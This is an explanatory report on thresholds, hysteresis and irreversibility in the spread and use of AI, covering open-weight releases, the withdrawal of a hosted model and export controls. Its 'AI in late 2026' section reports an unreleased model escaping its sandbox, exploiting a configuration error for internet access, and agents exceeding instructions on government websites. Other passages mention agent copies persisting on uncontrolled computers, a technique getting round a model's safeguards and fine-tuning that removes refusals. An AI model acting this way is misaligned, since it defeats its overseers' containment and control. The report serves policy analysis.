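# Irreversible Thresholds and Hysteresis in the Spread and Use of AI

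## Gradual AI progress and sudden consequences

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved fairly steadily for years, but some of the effects of using them may arrive all at once. The level at which a steadily changing cause produces an abrupt effect is called a threshold. Some effects reverse when the cause returns to its earlier level. Others outlast their cause, a property known as hysteresis, and in the extreme case nobody can undo them soon enough to matter. This difference matters to governments, companies and AI laboratories because people often defend a risky step by saying they can reverse it if it goes badly.

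### How a smooth rise produces a jump

On a winter night, the temperature in an unheated house falls from ten degrees Celsius to one over several hours, and nothing happens to the water pipe. The temperature keeps falling at the same pace, and somewhere below zero ice begins to form in the pipe. Ice takes up about nine per cent more room than the water it came from, so the growing plug squeezes the water trapped between it and a closed tap until the pipe splits. When the house warms up in the morning, the ice melts at about the temperature at which it formed, but the pipe stays split. Often the owner discovers the split only then, because the ice had been blocking it.

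A water pipe can cool from ten degrees Celsius to one without damage, then burst when the temperature falls a few degrees further. Even with a perfect temperature record, predicting the break requires knowing how water and pipes behave. Hourly inspections down to one degree would have found nothing wrong.

With AI, the steadily changing cause is usually capability or the price of a given capability. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks capability with a measure called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system should succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts, cites research from before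 2026 which estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's measure is an average over many software tasks, so it tracks the gradual cause. It does not show what happens in a particular office or industry when the systems used there become good enough.

Gradual improvement can make an AI system good enough to use quite suddenly. If a job has twenty steps and one failed step spoils the whole, a system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the job about 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it finishes about 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 82 per cent. Real systems notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so the true curve is different, but it bends in the same way. An employer who finds that checking and redoing failed work costs too much unless the system finishes four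 jobs in five would have no use for it at 95 per cent per step, but a great deal of use for it at 99.

If employers' break-even points for adopting AI are far apart, adoption rises gradually as each employer passes its own, which is a good reason to expect many effects of AI to be gradual. Adoption can jump if the break-even points are close together, as they might be for firms that do the same work at the same wages and buy the same software. It can also jump if each adoption makes the next more attractive, because competitors have to match a lower price, suppliers stop supporting the old way of working, and fewer people train for jobs that seem to be disappearing. In that case, adoption can keep rising after the original cause has stopped rising.

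*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who hand skilled tasks over to AI. In the model, a small improvement in AI capability can have discontinuous consequences for society if it crosses a critical level. The paper says that current evidence supports the skill-decay rates used in the model but does not yet support the critical level calculated from them. More broadly, the mechanisms by which gradual causes produce sudden changes are well understood, but showing that a particular one is at work in AI requires separate evidence.

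The effects of AI can also change suddenly without any change in its capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, points out that a better model does not automatically gain broader permissions, greater reliability or more influence in the real world. People grant the permissions, and when a company gives an existing system the password to its payment accounts, the system's errors can do more damage.

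### Models, weights and agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to the next layer. Each connection between two units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. Bengio and colleagues describe training as a long series of corrections, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model when its output is wrong. For the most advanced models, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

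Training produces a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which contain what the model has learned. A computer can copy them like any other file. Using them requires chips, and a large model needs many, but running a finished model on a modest scale costs a tiny fraction of what training it cost. Anyone who has the weights can also continue the training with a small set of new examples, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to read X-rays better, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

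Hosted models, which many writers call "closed", differ from open-weight models in that users never receive the weights. A question typed into ChatGPT travels over a network to servers that the developer or a contracted cloud company controls, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, refuse a customer, or correct a fault for every user at once. Control of the servers also made it possible to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from the American laboratory Anthropic, in 2026.

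An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), those who download such a model can use and modify it without restriction. They need no account with the developer or connection to it, and the developer does not see what they do. If the developer publishes a corrected version, each user decides whether to install it. "Open source" normally requires the developer to also release other components, such as the program code and the training data.

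Either kind of model can drive an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. Developers build agents by adding software that gives a model a memory, a web browser, access to files, or the ability to run programs. An agent asked to fix a fault in a website, for example, opens the relevant files, changes a line, runs a test, reads the error message and tries something else, perhaps dozens of times, before it reports back. A person can decide whether to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent's mistakes take effect as it makes them, and someone may read the record only afterwards.

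### Deployment and proliferation

Deployment means putting an AI system to use, whether the user is the developer, a customer or the general public. Laboratories, for example, run their newest models internally before outsiders have access. Proliferation means the spread of AI systems, or of the means to run them, to people and organisations the developer does not control. Public discussion often treats the two as one under words such as "release" and "spread", but either can happen almost without the other. A bank that installs a hosted assistant in every branch has deployed AI widely without causing proliferation, because the weights have not moved. If a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model to a single private server, that is proliferation, with hardly any deployment at first.

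Publishing a model's weights is the most direct route to proliferation, but weights can also be stolen or leaked. Distillation does not require the weights, because a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities even from hosted models, although it cannot by itself produce a model beyond the state of the art, since it needs a stronger model to learn from.

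Reversing a deployment is different from reversing proliferation. Somebody has the authority to switch off a deployed system, and the difficulty is what would be lost by doing so. Once copies have spread, there may be nobody with that authority. Every holder would have to agree to delete their copies, or somebody would have to find the copies and force the holders to delete them, and the developer may not even know how many copies exist.

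### AI in late 2026

By late 2026 agents were doing a substantial amount of skilled work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. These are internal measurements, and OpenAI adds that humans remain central to the work and that success varies a great deal by type of task. About 700 million people used AI every week at the beginning of the year, according to the headline of Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), an article about the *International AI Safety Report*, though the number is probably out of date. The pace of development may also be rising. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR study, published in November, which found AI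 development at Anthropic running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

Laboratories stopped or delayed their own work several times during the same year. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A second pause followed in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one incident, agents found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being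 asked. The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, instead connects the pause with a research model that had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and adds that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January. He said that no incident lay behind the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

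### Whether a step can be taken back

All of these pauses affected training runs and computers that the laboratories still controlled. OpenAI could stop a training run, change the arrangements and start again. The pauses therefore give little guidance about steps whose results the developer no longer controls, or steps after which other people have rearranged their work and lives. Those steps raise the questions of whether anyone could reverse a mistake and, if not, how useful a warning would be.

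A warning here is any information that a threshold is near, that somebody has crossed it, or that crossing it would be dangerous. Test results, accidents and forecasts can all be warnings. Bengio and colleagues describe the difficulty of acting on such information as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. The dilemma is much more serious when a step cannot be undone, because a late warning then allows people only to deal with the consequences. If the step is reversible, they can still correct it, though harm may already have occurred. We also can't assume that measurement will improve as the need for it grows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in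 November, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Four developments may prove irreversible. A developer may publish a model's weights and later regret it. Copies of AI agents may end up running on computers that no responsible party controls, and perhaps keep themselves running there. Firms and public services may reorganise around AI until doing without it would be ruinously expensive. People and institutions may also lose the ability to do work they have handed over to AI, leaving them unable to resume it if the AI fails or they want the work back.

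## Reversible thresholds, hysteresis and irreversible thresholds

People call a change irreversible when nobody can undo it, but also when undoing it would merely be expensive or slow. Scientists who study thresholds also disagree about whether a tipping point must be irreversible. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) start from a generic definition, in which a slight change in conditions can alter a system considerably. They observe that many definitions also require the system's change to be abrupt and irreversible. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) does not require irreversibility, because phase transitions such as freezing and melting can go in both directions.

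Whether a system jumps and whether it can come back are clearer as separate questions. Reversible thresholds, hysteresis and irreversible thresholds can all be defined with one short equation, which can also be used to calculate how long a system can stay beyond a threshold before it is too late to turn back.

### One equation with two resting states

The equation is

dx/dt = b + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, b is the driver, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. For example, x could be how far an industry relies on AI, from about −1 (hardly at all) to about 1 (heavily), and b could be how much better AI is than the old way of working. Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues use the same equation for parts of the climate in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021), and note that researchers commonly choose cubic equations for systems that tip and show hysteresis.

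The driver b pushes x steadily up or down. The term x is a feedback that pushes the state further in whichever direction it has already gone. In the industry, this could be suppliers and colleges adjusting to whatever most firms do. The term −x³ pushes the state back towards zero, with an effect that is negligible near zero and grows quickly further out. The system rests wherever the three terms on the right add up to zero.

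When b is zero, the resting states are −1, 0 and 1. If something nudges x from −1 to −0.9, its speed is −0.9 + 0.729, or about −0.17, so it sinks back towards −1. If something nudges x from 0 to 0.1, its speed is about +0.1, so it moves further away. The resting states at −1 and 1 are therefore stable, like a ball in a valley, while the one at 0 is unstable, like a ball on the hilltop between the two valleys. The resting states move as b changes.

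| Driver b | Low state | Border between them | High state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | none | none |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 |

As b rises, the low state and the border move closer together until they meet at x = −0.577, when b is about 0.385. Above that value of b, neither exists. As b falls, the high state and the border meet in the same way at b = −0.385. Kohler and colleagues give the exact limits as ±√(4/27). Mathematicians call each meeting a fold.

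### Once round the loop

Suppose the system starts in its low state, x = −1, at b = 0, and b rises slowly. At b = 0.2, x has risen to −0.88, and at b = 0.38 it has reached only −0.63. At b = 0.40 the low state no longer exists, and x rises to 1.16, a far larger change than all the earlier increases in b produced together.

Now b goes back down. At 0.38 the state is 1.15, compared with −0.63 on the way up. At zero, where b began, the state is 1. It stays high until b passes −0.385, and by −0.40 it has fallen to −1.16. If b then rises to zero again, the system returns to its starting state.

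The system leaves its old state when the driver, b, rises to the forward threshold of 0.385. It goes back only when b falls to the return threshold of −0.385. Hysteresis means that the return threshold lies below the forward threshold. Between the two, the system's state depends on its history as well as on the present value of b.

Stronger feedback widens the gap between the two thresholds. Multiplying the feedback term by a number a changes the equation to b + ax − x³ and puts the thresholds at b = ±2(a/3)^1.5. This gives ±0.385 at full strength (a = 1), ±0.136 at half strength and ±0.012 at a tenth. At a tenth, x still jumps, but a small reduction in b is enough to make it jump back. When a reaches zero, the two thresholds coincide and the system has a reversible threshold. Strictly speaking, x then changes steeply rather than jumping, but raising b from −0.001 to 0.001 still moves x from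 −0.1 to 0.1, and lowering b to −0.001 again returns x to −0.1.

The same equation can produce an irreversible threshold. Suppose the driver b cannot go below zero. If the system starts at −1 and the driver rises to 0.40 and then falls back to zero, the state ends at 1 and stays there, because the driver cannot reach the return threshold at −0.385. Many real drivers have a floor. Rainfall cannot be negative, and the best AI system that anyone can download does not get worse. A threshold is therefore irreversible if its return threshold does not exist or lies beyond what the actors can reach in the time that matters. Whether a given loop counts as hysteresis or as irreversible depends partly on who the actors are and what they can do.

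### Other ways back, and the evidence from nature

A floor on the driver b can keep it from reaching the return threshold, but the system can still return to its low state in other ways. At b = 0 the border between the valleys lies at x = 0, so a shove that carries the state from 1 to just below zero would let it settle at −1 with no change in the driver. Another way is to weaken the feedback. If b can fall only to −0.1, it cannot reach the return threshold of −0.385 at full feedback strength. At 0.4 of full strength the threshold moves to about −0.097, so lowering b to −0.1 drops the system to its low state. The feedback can then regain its full strength without the system jumping up again.

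Shallow lakes are an example of such a feedback. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) describes how plants on the bed of a clear lake keep the water clear by holding down sediment and limiting algae. In a murky lake, algae keep the water murky by shading out the plants. Nutrients drive the change from clear to murky, and cutting them back to their old level may not clear the water. Paige and colleagues conclude that restoration should target the feedbacks that maintain the unwanted state, since reversing the original change may not be enough.

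According to *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025), tropical forest turns to savanna when rainfall drops to about 1,500 millimetres a year, but savanna turns back to forest only at about 2,000. The return threshold is higher than the forward one because the harmful change here is a fall in rainfall. In a region with 1,800 millimetres, either landscape can persist. The model of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation in *Uniting Parametric Uncertainty and Tipping Diagrams* (2021) has a similar gap. Enough extra fresh water weakens the circulation, and the flow of fresh water then has to fall well below its earlier level before the strong circulation returns.

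To demonstrate hysteresis, researchers must show that the path back to a state differs from the path away from it. Paige and colleagues regard controlled experiments of that kind as largely infeasible for whole ecosystems. Ecologists therefore often compare many places at one moment. In tropical regions with moderate rainfall, tree cover clusters at two levels with little in between, as expected if there are two stable states. Critics reply that unnoticed differences between the places could produce the same clusters. A landscape that looks settled may also still be changing, too slowly for anyone to have noticed.

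The same problem will arise with AI. Nobody can run an experiment that moves an economy to high AI use and back again, and we can learn little about the way back from data on rising adoption, because no economy has yet reached the high state. The best evidence would come from firms that adopted an AI system and later gave it up, but they may not be typical, since the firms that found it hardest to give up would still be using it.

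### Overshoot and the inverse-square rule

After a system crosses a forward threshold, it takes time to change state. If b rises to 0.395, which is 0.01 beyond the threshold, and stays there, x takes about 24 units of time to move slowly past the place where the low state used to be. If b stays only 0.001 beyond the threshold, x takes about 75 units. By comparison, the system at b = 0 shrinks a small disturbance to about a third of its size in half a unit. An overshoot is a period beyond the forward threshold that ends before the system has settled in its new state. If the driver turns back soon enough, the system returns to its old state.

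The limit on such a stay follows from the equation. Close to the threshold, let y be the distance of x above −0.577 and e the excess of b over 0.385. For small y the equation becomes, approximately,

dy/dt = e + √3·y²

Suppose the excess rises to a peak R and falls again along a parabola, e = R − ct², with the peak at time zero. One can then try the straight path y = kt. It satisfies the equation at every moment only if k = R and c = √3·R². This path is the borderline case, because it runs from the low state to the border between the two valleys and stays balanced on it. A slightly higher peak tips the system, and a slightly lower one lets it fall back. The driver spends a time T = 2√(R/c) beyond the threshold, and putting in the value of c gives

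R × T² = 4/√3, or about 2.3

A peak excess of 0.01 therefore allows a stay of about 15 units of time, 0.02 allows about 11, and 0.04 about 7.6. Halving the excess makes the allowed stay about 1.4 times as long, while halving the stay allows four times the excess, so someone who has already crossed the threshold usually gains more by turning back quickly than by keeping the excess small.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, proved the general version for any system with a fold. The system avoids tipping if the product of a constant, the peak excess and the square of the time beyond the threshold is at most 16. The constant measures how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances near the threshold, so a slower system can stay beyond it longer. For the equation used here, the constant is about 6.9,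 which gives the same limit of 2.3. Slow recovery from small disturbances is also a proposed early-warning signal that a threshold is near.

They tried the rule on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, in which the driver is the share of sunlight that the region reflects. The present share is 0.47, and the monsoon in the model shuts down if the share stays above roughly 0.53. When the share peaked 0.005 above that threshold, the monsoon could survive about 30 years beyond it. When the share peaked 0.02 above, the monsoon could survive about 15 years, so quadrupling the excess halved the time, as the rule predicts. They acknowledge that the model is too simple to guide policy on the monsoon.

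The rule holds only if the excess is small, the driver changes slowly compared with the system, and the driver's path near its peak is roughly a parabola. Random shocks weaken the rule further, because they can tip a system that never reached the threshold. The low state is a full unit from the border at b = 0 but only about 0.45 from it at b = 0.3, so a shock of 0.5 that is harmless at b = 0 carries the system across at b = 0.3. With shocks, the system's return is not certain, and it becomes less likely as the excess grows and the system spends longer past the threshold.

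A system can recover from a large overshoot of a threshold but not from a smaller one that lasts longer. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) compares two paths of global warming in a simple model of the Atlantic circulation with a threshold at 4°C. The first path went 1°C over the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. The circulation dropped from 9 to 2 sverdrups (a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water per second) and did not recover however far the warming was reduced. The second path went 2°C over but settled within 1,150 years, and the circulation recovered. For the Amazon forest and the monsoon, which respond faster, the safe time above the threshold was only years or decades.

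Ritchie and colleagues conclude that for a slow system the point of no return lies somewhere beyond the threshold. How far beyond depends on how slowly the system responds, how fast the driver can fall, and the level at which the driver finally settles. Returning the driver exactly to the threshold is not enough, because in the equation above a state that has drifted upward during the overshoot gets back only if b falls far enough for the border to rise above that state again.

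Actors may not control an overshoot. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, studied pairs of systems in which a slow one tips and temporarily pushes a fast one over its own threshold. They count the overshoot as safe if the fast system can still return to its old state when the push ends. As they strengthened the connection between the two, the fast system went from no overshoot to a safe one and then to an unsafe one. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) describes conditions under which some ecosystem models keep up with a change in one direction and tip only when it reverses.

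All of this depends on inertia. An overshoot is harmless only if it is reversed before the transition finishes, and some transitions finish at once. If a company posts a confidential file on its website and removes it an hour later, anyone who downloaded it in the first minute still has it. Removing it sooner would only have reduced the number of people with a copy.

### Ratchets, absorbing states and costly changes

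Three other kinds of lasting change resemble an irreversible threshold, and the right response to each is different.

A ratchet is a change in which every small step is permanent and there is no jump. The simplest example is a state x equal to the highest level its driver b has ever reached. If b goes from 0 to 0.4, x rises smoothly to 0.4 and stays there when b returns to zero. Stopping early always prevents some permanent loss. With a threshold at 0.385, stopping at 0.38 prevents all of the loss, while stopping at 0.40 prevents none of it unless the driver also turns back in time. A ratchet also has no single moment when people are likely to become alarmed.

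An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, whatever the driver does. In a simple model, an animal population grows at a rate of r times its current size, where r depends on food and hunting. Once the population is zero, growth is zero for every value of r, so there is no return threshold. Chance makes absorbing states especially dangerous. If the risk of entering one is 2 per cent a year, the risk over fifty years is about 64 per cent, because no later good year can bring the system back. If a shock moves a system between two ordinary stable states, a later shock can sometimes push it back.

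Some changes are possible but costly to undo, and these may last as long as irreversible ones. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) models the harvesting of a resource that reproduces more slowly once its stock falls below a tipping point. The stock can recover if the harvester accepts a period of austerity, but this is not always worthwhile. With hysteresis, even a tiny drop below the tipping point can become permanent because the austerity would cost too much. An observer who saw only the depleted stock could not tell whether recovery was physically impossible or just too costly. The difference would become clear if circumstances changed, for instance if a government offered to pay for the recovery or the resource became more valuable.

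### Degrees of irreversibility

Irreversibility comes in degrees, and the most obvious measure is how much work or money it takes to undo a change. Undoing it may take a few hours of work, a year's profit, or more money than everyone concerned could raise. In the last case, the change has in practice crossed an irreversible threshold. The amount needed can also change over time. Equipment for the old way of working grows scarcer and more expensive after a switch, while copying or rebuilding something digital tends to get cheaper.

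The time a reversal takes is a second measure of irreversibility. Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk (2025), in *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model*, describe parts of the climate whose changes sustain themselves past a critical temperature and are effectively irreversible on human timescales. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. The paper's version of the cubic equation has a timescale in front of dx/dt. Raising that timescale from a year to a century leaves both thresholds unchanged and multiplies every delay by a hundred. If one unit of time is ten years and the driver is held 0.01 below the return threshold, the system takes about 240 years just to pass the point where the high state used to be. A change that slow to reverse is effectively permanent for a government that faces voters within five years.

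The remaining measure is who would have to act. A change that one person can reverse is very different from one that needs a treaty to reverse, even if both would cost the same. The 2017 monsoon paper notes that the sunlight-reflecting haze over India is regional, so cutting it needs no worldwide agreement, and rapid action to reverse it may be politically easier. The 2025 paper on resources notes that several harvesters would find it harder than one to stay above a tipping point, since each gains from taking more. Similarly, the operator of a hosted model can switch it off alone, but recalling copied weights would require everyone with a copy to act.

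A change can be easy to reverse by one of the three measures and hard by another. Deleting a copied file takes each holder a second and costs almost nothing, but the holders may never all delete it.

### Four hard cases

**Extinction** seems to be the clearest example of an absorbing state, but a population can cross a threshold before it reaches zero. Many animals become so thinly spread at low numbers that they can't find mates, which biologists call an Allee effect. Below some threshold, the population shrinks even if hunting stops. The years between crossing that threshold and the death of the last animal are an overshoot, during which people can still add animals or bring the survivors together. Reversibility also depends on whether the whole species has died out or only its wild population. Hunters killed the last wild Arabian oryx in 1972, and zoos returned animals to Oman ten years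 later. Extinction in the wild was reversible because a captive herd existed. Without one, neither protected land nor money could have brought the animals back by ordinary breeding.

Each person who learns a leaked secret enters something close to an absorbing state, since people can't forget on request, while the number who know it grows as a ratchet, one reader at a time unless a newspaper prints it and the number jumps. The harm may still be reversible. If the secret is a password, its owner can change it and make the leaked version useless, even though thousands of people know it, but a list of informants' names can't be changed. Anyone who calls a leak irreversible should therefore say whether they mean the knowledge or what people can do with it.

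The repeal of a law is the easiest change to reverse, at least on paper. If a legislature decides by simple majority, a law can pass when support rises above half and be repealed when support falls below half, so the forward and return thresholds are the same. Constitutional clauses often have hysteresis by design. Where adding and removing a clause both take two-thirds of the votes, support has to reach two-thirds to add it and then fall to one-third before opponents can remove it. Germany's constitution forbids amendments to certain basic principles, which leaves no return threshold within the ordinary procedure, though a new constitution could replace the old one. The effects of a repeal may also outlast it. If a legislature lifts the protection of a wetland for two years and builders drain it, the wetland will still be gone when the protection returns.

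Deleting an AI model can be reversed if a backup exists, since an engineer can restore the weights from it. If other people hold copies, the developer's deletion removes only its own. Without any copy, the exact model is gone for practical purposes, because training usually involves random choices and a second run on the same data would ordinarily produce different weights. The developer can still pay to train a model of equal ability, and the cost is likely to fall as chips and methods improve. That would serve a customer who wanted the model's services, but the loss is irreversible for a researcher who wanted to study that particular model.

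## Published model weights

A developer who deletes a model can restore it if a copy survives. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot fully withdraw them, because copies remain on machines that the developer cannot find or reach.

### Why nobody can call published weights back

Copying weights costs almost nothing compared with producing them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has at least two trillion parameters (essentially its weights), according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. At one byte each, two trillion weights make a two-terabyte file, which a gigabit internet connection can download in about four and a half hours. The copy works exactly as well as the original and never wears out.

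The developer also doesn't know who has a copy. A website that hosts the file may record who downloaded it, but not whom they gave it to. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report that removing weights from a site such as Hugging Face, where developers post most open models, does not stop people who already have them from sharing them in other ways. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no central host could take the file down.

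Many holders also build new models from their copy. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A recall of Qwen would have to reach these derivatives too, and many of their users may not know that their model came from Qwen.

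Finally, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. Hospitals and banks like open weights partly because they can run them without sending confidential data elsewhere, but the same privacy hides misuse. Users can remove a model's built-in safeguards, or weaken them by accident while adapting it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but developers can rarely enforce it when they can't see how the model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta models whose licence prohibited this.

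Each of these obstacles can sometimes be overcome on its own. A host can delete a file, and investigators can trace some of the holders. But a recall works only if it reaches every copy, and nobody could confirm that it had. The existence of a public copy is therefore close to an absorbing state, in the terms of the previous section.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Hosted models are different, as Anthropic's customers found out in June 2026. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence.

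At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday in 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, while its other models remained available. The company later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the order was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Officials can also treat it as an export when a company gives a foreigner inside the country access to a controlled product.

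*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it also reports that US government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

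The government approved the return of Mythos to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable came back the next day, after nineteen days offline. Its new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Subscribers on several plans could use Fable for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and then had to buy credits.

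Anthropic could withdraw and repair Fable for everyone because it controlled the servers. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, the directive could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but anyone who had downloaded the model during those three days could have kept using it without the new classifier.

Access to Fable returned almost to its old state, but the withdrawal couldn't take back the answers the model had already given, which other developers could use for distillation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in July a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 this way on Anthropic's leading model. Even if the accusation is wrong, turning off a hosted model does not remove imitations that already exist.

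The withdrawal also damaged customers' trust, which will probably be difficult to repair, according to an article in Lawfare. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls, and Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted control over the AI they use. Withdrawing a hosted model may therefore have increased demand for models that can't be withdrawn. So far the evidence for this is mostly advertising and commentary. In the middle of 2026, Chinese models processed roughly 61 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. But OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, and the figure doesn't show how many switched because of Fable.

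### How each release lowers the bar for the next

People who decide whether to publish a model often ask about its marginal risk, meaning the risk it would add to what already exists. Under NTIA's definition, a risk is marginal only if it is greater than the risk from a comparable model whose weights are not widely available, from other technology such as search engines, and from models whose weights are already public.

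The third condition creates a ratchet. Suppose reviewers score the danger of models from 0 to 100, the most dangerous public model scores 20, and they approve any release that scores at most 5 points above the most dangerous public model. Developers then publish models that score 25, 30, 35 and 40, one after another. Each passes, although the reviewers would have rejected the model scoring 40 if it had come first. If they had measured every model against the original 20, they would have approved only the first. The highest public score never falls, because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases.

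Under a marginal test, which counts only the risk a model adds beyond models already available, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues point out that a company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another company considers too dangerous to publish. The cautious company's own model then adds little risk, so the test would allow its release as well.

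Reviewers' mistakes also accumulate in one direction. A developer can publish a wrongly rejected model once reviewers find their mistake, but a wrongly approved model stays public and becomes the standard of comparison for the next one. So even if reviewers make both mistakes equally often, the capability of public models will drift above the level they intended.

This reasoning still holds for a single decision. If an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding another one deprives researchers and businesses of it while doing little to stop an attacker. Anthropic made the same argument against the Fable directive, pointing out that other models could find the same vulnerabilities. NTIA adds that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one. Public models can also become less dangerous without being withdrawn, for instance when software companies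 fix the flaws those models can find.

The problem is that reviewers apply the marginal test repeatedly without adding up the results. They could keep the test and also measure the total change since a fixed date, or ask whether they would have approved the last five releases as a single release. Either approach would require estimates of danger that are comparable over several years, which would be hard to produce. NTIA observes that most research on these models examines those already released, so evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release.

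### What remains under control

Using published weights on a large scale also requires a lot of hardware. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and running it would take more memory still. Few individuals own that many chips, so most users of such a model rent computers or pay a company to run it for them. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes legal tools such as takedown requests more effective against them.

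Governments can also control access to chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. In November the US Commerce Department announced a rule meant to close a loophole, described in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), that lets Chinese companies use restricted American chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Exporters will need a licence if a data centre is to give companies based in China, Russia and some other countries more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

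That many chips could hold about thirty copies of a two-trillion-weight model. The limit could therefore make it harder to train a successor or serve millions of customers, but it wouldn't stop a group from running the model for its own use. Smaller open-weight models need far fewer chips, and some run on a single computer.

Commercial use is the easiest to restrict because authorities can find companies and penalise them. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. This might greatly reduce ordinary use. But in a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American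 businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning them.

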